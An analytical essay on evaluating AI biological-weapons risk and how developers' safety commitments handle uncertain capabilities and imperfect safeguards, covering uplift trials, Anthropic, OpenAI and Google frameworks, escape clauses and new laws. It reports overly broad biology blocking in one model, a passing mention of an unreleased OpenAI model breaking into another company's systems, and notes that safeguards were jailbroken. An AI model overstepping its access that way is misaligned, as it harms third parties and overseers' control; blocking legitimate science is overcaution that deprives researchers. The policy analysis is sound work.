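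A good written plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory, with eight people and fairly basic tasks. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people suppose. Eight people were too few to settle the question, so the company co-sponsored a larger study with the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention.

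### The laboratory trial of 2025

The same two organisations funded what is probably that larger study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together modelled how to make a virus. Nobody told them how to do the tasks or which materials to use. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

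The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed them, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have been ahead. Its success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

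Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% with the internet and 40% with models. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. By a rough calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting such an increase. That increase could matter a great deal because it would push the success rate above 10%, Karnofsky's example of a substantial chance, though the trial covered only part of what the attacker he describes has to do.

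The trial does rule out a very large effect. Only 4 of the 77 novices who had models succeeded, which is far too few for a true success rate anywhere near 40%. The models of mid-2025 therefore did not turn ordinary novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks.

The result's implications for a real attacker are less clear. The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants were given a laboratory and materials and never had to join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask another person for help, and they had only eight weeks, while Karnofsky's attacker can spend six months.

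The models appear more helpful when partial progress is counted. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step. On one core task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).

The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) This analysis gives about an 86% chance that models help at all. The researchers added it after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned.

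The same analysis puts the advantage on the whole core sequence at only 1.32. If the steps were independent, an advantage of 1.4 on each of five steps would multiply to about 5.4 (1.4⁵). The data show no sign of this compounding, perhaps because someone who is good at one task tends to be good at the others, with or without a model.

### Why novices did better on a computer

Models helped novices much more when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave problems from eight sets of tests to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology, who had up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper's figure of "4.16× more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On three of the four tests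 with an expert score, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

That is a larger increase than the laboratory trial's confidence interval allows, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The two studies measured different things. In a computer-based task, the model can do everything except submit the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them, which suggests that people gained a lot just by accepting what the model told them.

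In a laboratory, someone has to carry out the advice. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows how to do the physical work. Mistakes also matter more in the laboratory. A wrong answer on a test loses one question, but the models often recommended the wrong materials for laboratory work, and a novice might not find out until an attempt had failed. Hong and colleagues add that experts write the test questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or when to doubt the reply.

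The comparison also depends on what the internet group starts with. In one of the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the research paper behind the task. The model group lost its advantage, scoring 53% against 58% for the internet group. Models may therefore help novices partly by finding the right source, though the researchers had accidentally left out some of the task's instructions, and models refused some requests.

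The laboratory trial is more relevant than the screen-based study for judging whether a beginner could make a weapon. Someone who already has laboratory skills and needs advice from a neighbouring field may be more like the participants in the screen-based study. The gap between the two studies' results could narrow as people learn to use models better. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to a model, even though a picture can be the easiest way to explain what has gone wrong.

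Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, because 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of trouble getting past them. The figure is alarming, but it doesn't fully support that conclusion. It counts people who didn't mention a problem while answering test questions, and it doesn't show how the same safeguards would respond to someone asking for help with an actual weapon.

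### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it explained why it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. But those results weren't enough for a strong argument that the risk was high.

Slower studies could in principle settle the matter, but more powerful models are available before they finish. The laboratory trial began in June 2025, when Claude Opus 4 was among the best models, and its results appeared in February 2026. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6. A trial with four times as many people would give a clearer answer, but it would probably take longer.

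This delay weakens reassuring results more than worrying ones. If a trial had shown that Opus 4 greatly helped novices, nobody would need to repeat it for the more capable Opus 4.6. But a trial that finds little help from an old model doesn't show how much a new one would help. Quick tests have the opposite weakness, since they are convincing only when a model fails them. A developer may therefore have no good evidence either way when it has to decide whether a new and capable model has the dangerous capability.

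A commitment can specify what happens when a company is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's policy in 2025 required stronger safeguards if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below. This rule works well as long as some models are weak enough to fail the tests. When every leading model passes them, the company has to assume each time that the model has reached the threshold, and the tests no longer affect the decision.

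Anthropic hoped that a model reaching a capability threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act too. It now concedes that its case to them is weak when it is unsure whether a model has reached the threshold. A company can add a filter to its own model as a precaution, but it will struggle to get a law passed on the basis of that uncertainty.

### What companies decided

When Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model needed them. It said it might remove them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic could rule out the need for ASL-3 in Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker model it released at the same time. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly gave a model its High rating for biological risk as a precaution.

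Nine months later, Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about how much risk Opus 4 posed. It had not repeated the planning trial with Opus 4.6, because it now keeps such expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the stronger safeguards. It requires those safeguards, without a trial, for any model about as capable as Opus 4. This is sensible for a company with a limited budget, but it means that researchers learn less about the models people worry about most.

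Its later decisions on its most capable models went as follows.

| Date | Model | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Possibly reached | Not reached |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |

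Anthropic's assessment may have changed in substance between June and September. In June it treated Mythos 5 as having the capability, as a precaution. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of that release, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons. In September Anthropic said it judged Mythos 5.1 to have the capability. It remained cautious about its smaller models. It thought Claude Sonnet 5 could give limited help, though it was uncertain about this, and it treated the later Sonnet 5.5 as having reached CB-1, releasing it with the protections used for Opus 5.

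Anthropic handled doubt differently at the two thresholds. When unsure, it assumed that its models had reached the threshold for known weapons but concluded that they had not reached the one for novel weapons, even though it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

A change in the definition of CB-2 may partly explain this. In February, Anthropic described the threat as moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, making novel weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, says the newer version requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, and the new wording may well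 be easier to test. But a model could help an expert team a lot without replacing its best scientist, so the wording matters in close cases such as Mythos 5.

Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with the result. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the published evidence on Mythos 5.1, concludes that the model probably hasn't reached CB-2, but criticises how Anthropic decided this. Anthropic relied heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may understate its ability. They are most concerned that Anthropic reported no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine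 for other dangers.

The last criticism seems the most important, and it would be fairly easy to address. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's Risk Reports with access to nonpublic information. Outside experts couldn't remove the uncertainty, but they could say whether they would have made the same decision, which is useful when the people who decide work for the company that wants to release the model.

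### What precaution costs

If tests can't settle whether a model has the dangerous capability, a company can assume that it does, but the resulting safeguards can also hinder biologists' work. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic says that older models such as Opus 4 couldn't meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research, while its newer ones can handle far more complex science. This is why the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, covered much more of biology.

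The health-industry outlet HLTH (2026) reported that Fable 5 would pass many biology and chemistry questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of diverted questions "sometimes comically" broad, but still thought Fable was very obviously the best model available. Getting an answer from the second-best model is a much smaller loss than getting a refusal, though a scientist with a hard problem may need the best one.

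*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut these biology blocks by about 85% in August. The company wanted to reduce false alarms, and it still barred work with both peaceful and dangerous uses in fields such as virology and toxicology. By its own later standard, most of the original blocks had been unnecessary. The episode can support either side. Scientists lost some help for two months, but the company could correct that mistake once it had better filters or more experience, whereas nobody can correct a mistake that leads to an epidemic.

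How sure a developer needs to be that a model is dangerous depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the developer isn't sure. The filter costs $100 million, and the model, if dangerous, would add $5 billion a year in expected damage. If the filter would prevent nearly all of that damage, it is worth having whenever the chance that the model has the capability is above about 2% (100 million ÷ 5 billion). If the only effective measure were a delay costing $4 billion, the chance would have to be above 80%.

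This is a good argument for what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, when the precautions were mainly filters and somewhat better security. Anthropic says it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards on its own and at reasonable cost. It doubts it can do the same with the safeguards needed at higher levels of capability, some of which may be impossible without help from governments or other companies. A developer may then have to choose between releasing a model with inadequate protection and holding it back, and the weak evidence that justified a filter may not justify a long delay.

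The calculation also needs a probability, and a phrase like "with some uncertainty" doesn't provide one. It could mean a 5% chance that Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-2, or a 30% chance. With the same $5 billion at stake, a $1 billion safeguard would be a waste of money at 5% but well worth buying at 30%.

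## How commitments can be written when safeguards may fall short

A developer can decide in advance how it will act even if it is unsure what its model can do or how well its filter will work. The wording of that commitment matters more when safeguards fail, because a commitment that assumes they work may turn out to require an endless pause, or nothing at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published such policies.

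### What has to stop

A commitment can forbid a developer from releasing a model, training it further, or keeping it at all. Withholding a release addresses the problem of filters that outsiders can bypass, because they have no service to attack. The company can also reverse the decision in a day. But the weights still exist, and someone can steal them.

If a company pauses training, thieves can't steal anything stronger than the models it already has. A pause does little when a filter fails, because people can keep attacking the models in service. Only a rule on storage, like the one in Karnofsky's example, covers a dangerous model that the company has already made and can't guard. The company might not have to delete the model. It could move the weights to a well-guarded computer with no outside connection, though it would then earn nothing from them.

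The more burdensome a commitment would be, the more reason a company has to conclude that its model is still below the threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its policy. The incentive is a serious problem in biology, where the tests are so ambiguous that an honest expert can defend either conclusion. A company may be more willing to admit that its filter has failed if the admission only delays a release than if it stops all training.

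### How early to act

Under Karnofsky's idea of a buffer, a company starts building safeguards when a test shows that a model has reached a warning level, which lies below the dangerous capability itself. Suppose the safeguards take nine months to build and the company tests its models every three months. A model might reach the warning level just after a test, and the company would then find out three months later. The safeguards would therefore be ready nine to twelve months after a model reaches the warning level.

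If models take twelve months to get from the warning level to the dangerous capability, the safeguards are always ready in time. If they take only six, the company has to pause for three to six months. In general, the pause lasts

d + S − B

months, where d is the delay in noticing (0 to 3), S is the time needed to build the safeguards and B is the buffer. If the result is zero or less, the company doesn't have to pause.

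| Case | Buffer | Building time | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long buffer | 12 months | 9 months | None |
| Short buffer | 6 months | 9 months | 3–6 months |
| Long buffer, but models improve twice as fast as expected | 6 months | 9 months | 3–6 months |
| Long buffer, but a red team breaks the filter and the repair takes four months | 12 months | 13 months | 1–4 months |
| Both problems at once | 6 months | 13 months | 7–10 months |

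A company that expected no pause can therefore face one of seven to ten months. It can choose how far below the dangerous level of capability to set the warning level, but it can only guess how long models will take to get from one to the other. If the safeguards may let some misuse through, the gap also has to leave time for at least one failed attempt at building them.

A longer buffer also has drawbacks. The company will sometimes build safeguards for a capability that takes years to arrive, and if it switches them on as soon as they are ready, biologists may lose some AI help up to three months early. The buffer also requires a test that models can still fail. Leading models now pass most of the quick tests for known weapons, so little of the buffer remains there.

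The strongest security would require a much longer pause. If building that security takes three years, a twelve-month buffer implies a pause of 24 to 27 months, which few companies would accept.

### Measures, results and arguments

The simplest standard for safeguards is a list of required measures, such as refusal training, classifiers, identity checks and a bounty programme. With such a list, staff know what to build and an auditor can check each item. But a company can complete every item and still have a filter that a specialist can bypass in a few hours.

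A standard can instead describe a result, such as Karnofsky's requirement that a determined actor reliably fails to get the advice. This addresses the outcome that matters. A filter that lets some of the advice through clearly doesn't meet the standard, but it is hard to show that any filter does. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky suggests that a red team, perhaps from outside the company, should certify safeguards only if it fails to defeat them. He leaves open how long the team should spend trying.

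If sixty testers, each as skilled as a typical attacker, spend two weeks on a model and all fail, the success rate could still be nearly 5%. If each had a 5% chance of success, all sixty would fail about one time in twenty (0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%). At a rate of nearly 5%, almost fifty of 1,000 people outside the company might get through with the same effort. Because one success that someone shares can be enough, a claim that an attacker "reliably fails" would need far more testing than this.

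Read strictly, the standard might keep every model above the threshold off the market, since the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. A company could replace the absolute wording with a measurable limit, such as requiring that no expert team find a universal jailbreak within 100 hours. Outsiders could then see whether the company had met its commitment. But the number would be somewhat arbitrary, and safeguards that hold for 100 hours might still fail against a group that can spend a year.

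The remaining option is to require a safety case, which is an argument for the model's safety that reviewers must accept. A safety case can cover everything that a list or a single test leaves out, including how many people are likely to try to build a weapon and whether DNA suppliers would stop them. Requiring one also gives the reviewers a lot of discretion, which is worrying if they work for the company that wants to release the model.

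OpenAI's safety commitment used to depend on a test result and now depends on an argument about its safeguards. Its first framework allowed deployment only if a model scored "medium" or lower after mitigation. The second, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes repeating the capability tests with safeguards switched on as a flawed approach, and assesses each safeguard separately. This is an improvement in one respect, because a model that refuses ordinary test questions may still answer jailbreaks. But the old rule set a fixed threshold, so people could see whether a model had crossed it.

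Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends vague early standards. The American nuclear regulator can put numbers on the risk of damage to a reactor core because it deals with a specific, limited set of accidents. With AI, nobody can study the dangerous systems until they exist, so he thinks waiting for rigorous standards would in practice mean having none. He would rather critics ask how often companies revise their commitments and whether they eventually answer the questions they left open. This defence was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker in 2026, when Anthropic has judged that one of its models has reached the threshold for known weapons.

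### Absolute and added risk

A company that commits to limiting risk also has to state what it compares the risk with. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with filters that fail equally often. Attackers whom one company turns away go to another, and together the five models cause one additional attack a year. If any one company withdrew its model, there would still be one additional attack a year. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds nothing to the risk from the other four.

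Measuring absolute risk avoids this result. Each of the five companies would have to admit that the risk is unacceptable, and a company bound by an absolute limit would have to stop. But if it stopped alone, the number of attacks would stay the same, and the company would lose customers and influence over the others. Added risk is therefore the right measure for deciding whether one company's pause would help, while governments need to know the absolute risk because they can restrain all five companies at once.

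OpenAI uses both a fixed baseline and a changing one. It measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can't seem harmless just because a rival's chatbot offers similar help. But when OpenAI judges whether the safeguards are good enough, its advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments". Weak safeguards might therefore be approved because other companies' safeguards are weaker.

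According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on an argument about added risk. This requirement makes the argument harder to use casually and lets the public know when the company has relied on it.

### Escape clauses

An escape clause lets a company stop complying with its safety commitments when a less careful rival is about to overtake it. METR suggested detailed wording for such clauses early on, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer.

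In practice, the trigger for exceptions has varied considerably. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's first policy allowed exceptions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. In the second version, the exception applied as soon as another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent mitigations. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate the risk.

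OpenAI's clause applies once the company has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements, on three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support this claim.

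The last condition prevents two companies with the same clause from weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither may let its safeguards fall below the other's. But both could still weaken their safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than those of a third company that has hardly any.

In return for the exception, a company that invokes an escape clause has to explain publicly why it isn't keeping its original promise, which could help persuade lawmakers to act. The most useful admission would be that the company considers the risk too high and is going ahead only because of its rivals. OpenAI's wording doesn't require this admission and hardly could, because the company may use the clause only if it thinks the change adds no meaningful risk.

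Critics object that such clauses make the promise empty, and some arithmetic supports them. If a company has eleven rivals, and each has a 20% chance of lacking equivalent safeguards in a given year, the chance that at least one lacks them is 91% (1 − 0.8¹¹). If one such rival is enough to trigger the clause, the company could invoke it in about nine years out of ten. In 2026 a company could easily have named such a rival, given how cheaply FAR.AI got past the safeguards of two well-known models.

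Williams and Freund add that an escape clause rewards a company for arguing that it adds little risk, even when it adds a lot. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they point out that the clause had always made Anthropic's promise to do so conditional. But many people seem to have taken the promise as binding, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

The case for some exception is still fairly strong. Without one, only companies that take the danger seriously would stop, and a company that foresees this may prefer not to promise anything. A narrower exception would weaken the commitment less. It could apply only to a named rival whose models are at least as capable, and expire after three months unless the company publishes new evidence. The company would then have to restore its safeguards once the rival improved its own, instead of keeping the lower standard by default.

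### Steps short of a pause

A company is more likely to carry out a response that disrupts its business less than a pause would, such as releasing the model only to people it has checked. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now". CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a similar decision in November, when OpenAI gave a model that finds and exploits security flaws to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI planned to extend access over the coming weeks to everyone approved for the same access programme.

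Limiting a model's release makes flaws in its filter matter less, because fewer people can try to get past it. But a limited release can become a full one through a series of extensions that each seem minor. A commitment could prevent this by stating what the company must find before each extension, for instance that 1,000 users used the model for three months and none got past the filter.

A company could also withdraw a model, or part of what it does, after a safeguard fails. In the earlier worked example, a one-month failure added 0.07 successful attacks if people need continuing help, but up to 0.63 if they can save everything they need in one session. Since nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth, a good rule would require the company to act within hours and investigate afterwards. Anthropic already had a way of sending biology questions to an older model, and a company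 could do this for all such questions until it repairs the filter, without switching off the whole service.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind for a different danger. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company monitors models in training for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious level is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity.

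This rule is strong because uncertainty leads to a stop. OpenAI's promise about failed safeguards in its Preparedness Framework is much looser. If there is reasonable evidence that safeguards aren't working as expected, OpenAI will check the evidence and review whether they are still sufficient. The framework sets no deadline for this, and the model can stay in service in the meantime. A fixed deadline would let people interrupt biologists' work by falsely claiming to have found jailbreaks, so OpenAI would need a quick way to test such claims.

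### Who decides, and who checks

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members for a year at a time. He or his designate also makes the final decision, and may do so without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

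This arrangement is quick, and it makes clear who is responsible. But the people who decide whether an imperfect filter is good enough are also responsible for the company's revenue. If the board is the main check on them, it has to learn of a problem in time and understand it well enough to overrule them.

Outside experts could supply that understanding. OpenAI's framework provides for independent tests of capabilities and safeguards, but only if the company thinks a deployment warrants them and suitable testers are available. In November 2026 the company went further with a pilot, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It places Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce within the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. None of the four is mainly a biosecurity organisation,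 so we may not learn much about weapons from it.

A third party checks every year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only when the model is very highly capable and the company has heavily redacted the report. Anthropic replies that no well-established organisations exist to do more. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them. This seems right, because people are unlikely to start an auditing firm unless they expect customers.

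Specific commitments are also easier to audit. An auditor can easily check whether a company has completed a list of measures, but checking whether it has "sufficiently" reduced a risk means repeating the company's judgement. Vaguer standards therefore require more independent and expert auditors.

### The current OpenAI and Google frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The company must then have strong enough security while developing the model and strong enough protection against misuse before releasing it.

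To show this, staff write a report that lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work and what risk remains. OpenAI accepts three kinds of claim about malicious users: that they can't get the help, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. Staff choose a measure and a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the framework contains no such levels, only examples of possible tests. The newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that without a stated level of assurance it "isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair for biology, because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the company had kept its commitment.

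If the safeguards fall short at the High level, the advisory group can ask for better ones or recommend a different kind of deployment, such as a limited release. The Critical level covers models that enable an expert to create a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can carry out the whole process without human help. At this level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the firmest promise in the document, although OpenAI itself sets the standard for ending the halt. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to delete a model.

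Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, and the first version of its framework, in 2024, already covered models that reached one before safeguards were ready. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes the company as saying it would put deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise warning tests. The second option weakens the promise considerably, since a more precise test doesn't fix an inadequate safeguard. The second version, in February 2025, required a safety case for each critical level of misuse that a model had reached, and a company body had to find it adequate before general release. Google also warned that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, which is much like an escape clause without conditions.

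Google DeepMind released version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. It adds tracked levels, which *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) describes as tiers below the company's red lines. These levels can serve as a buffer, because a model passes them before it reaches the critical level. For misuse risks, the new version also raises security above RAND's SL2, adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, which are roughly the attackers RAND assigns to SL3.

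*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that version of the framework, considers it an improvement overall but finds its governance section thin. Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. In practice it does invite some scrutiny, and its safety report for the Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), includes independent external testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

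The two companies' standards are thus quite similar, since both call for an argument and let people inside the company judge it. OpenAI is clearer about who decides and what happens at the highest level. Google does better on Karnofsky's test because it has revised its text more often. Google DeepMind lists four versions in two years.

OpenAI's framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said in August it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the existing thresholds in September, and by mid-November the company had apparently not published a new version. Its 18 November *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how it contains models during research, monitors them during internal use and protects against misuse after release.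 Most of the changes announced so far concern models that misbehave during training, so the rewrite may leave the standard for biological misuse as vague as it is now.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, and reviews whether they are adequate before deploying a model. The law doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk or require a pause if the mitigations fall short. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

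Because a company can comply by keeping a modest promise but can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking an ambitious one, its lawyers have a reason to prefer modest promises. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the discovery of a new jailbreak doesn't count as one by itself.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach as amended. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped this ban.

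The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a real conditional commitment. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must set the criteria beforehand and include a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that work less well than expected. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must reduce them before proceeding, and may have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires all developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks.

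Some companies now keep a separate document for these laws. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and explained that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Regulators might be unable to enforce a company's most ambitious promises, depending on which document they treat as binding. Even under the European code, the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk, and regulators have to decide whether to challenge them.

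## What happened when companies applied their commitments

Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, so it has the longest experience of applying one. By May 2026 it had issued eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The biggest change came in February 2026, when the company dropped its promise to pause.

### The original pause rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 original as a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that reached a capability threshold would need the next level up. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it hoped to know better what they should contain once its models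 were closer to needing them.

In the 2025 version, Anthropic said that if a model needed ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready, it would begin with substitutes that gave the same level of assurance, such as sending questions in one field to a weaker model or moving the weights to an isolated network. It would withdraw the model from service if no substitute protected well enough against misuse, and delete the weights if none made them secure enough. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until security was adequate.

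According to a footnote, this rule let training continue if security was adequate, even if the protection against misuse, such as a filter, was broken or not ready. That makes some sense, because outsiders can't attack the filter on a model that isn't in service. But it means the training pause depended entirely on security, the safeguard that outsiders are least able to check.

Anthropic expected to rarely need these restrictions. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had the ASL-3 safeguards ready, so it didn't have to hold the model back.

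Anthropic had already found that even the routine parts of its policy were hard to follow exactly. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which can make the model look less capable than it is. The policy had also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" below the danger level, but the tests in one field weren't designed to establish this buffer, and no available technique could predict it with confidence.

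The company judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk, and it deserves some credit for disclosing them. As part of its response, it extended the required interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That is a reasonable way to address a three-day delay, but the missing buffer was more serious, because a company can't keep a commitment to act early without knowing how early it is acting.

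### Which employees the security standard covers

Anthropic amended the policy again on 14 May 2025, the same month it first applied ASL-3. The security standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from the threats it had to protect against. The amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone else a state had compromised.

An employee counts here as a "sophisticated" insider, regardless of skill, if they have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, so the only employees it covers are those who would have to break into these systems. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is meant to stop disgruntled employees.

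Karnofsky says people at Anthropic had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required stopping even technical staff with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he thinks Anthropic probably meets that weaker standard even without its limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which were a main focus of the security work.

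Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it was due to become binding. The company called the amendment minor, and it may have been an honest correction of a badly drafted standard. If Anthropic had kept the older wording and failed to meet it, it would have had to adopt an equivalent substitute or delete the weights of its best model. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the older standard. The episode shows how a company can keep a conditional commitment by changing what the commitment requires, without changing the capability threshold.

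### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic promises to keep at least the ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt security at the level of RAND's SL4, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves.

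Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could lower them if rivals had nothing similar. It now begins with less demanding safeguards and goes further only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost.

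Anthropic replaced the pause rule with Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report estimating the risk from its models, including unreleased ones that pose significant additional risk. The reports must also address any gap between Anthropic's own protections and those it recommends for the industry. The Roadmap lists goals for security, safeguards and other areas. Anthropic describes these as public goals, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress.

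The company changed its promise about more dangerous future models but did not weaken any safeguard already in use. Someone who tried to get weapons advice from Claude the day after the change faced the same filters as the day before.

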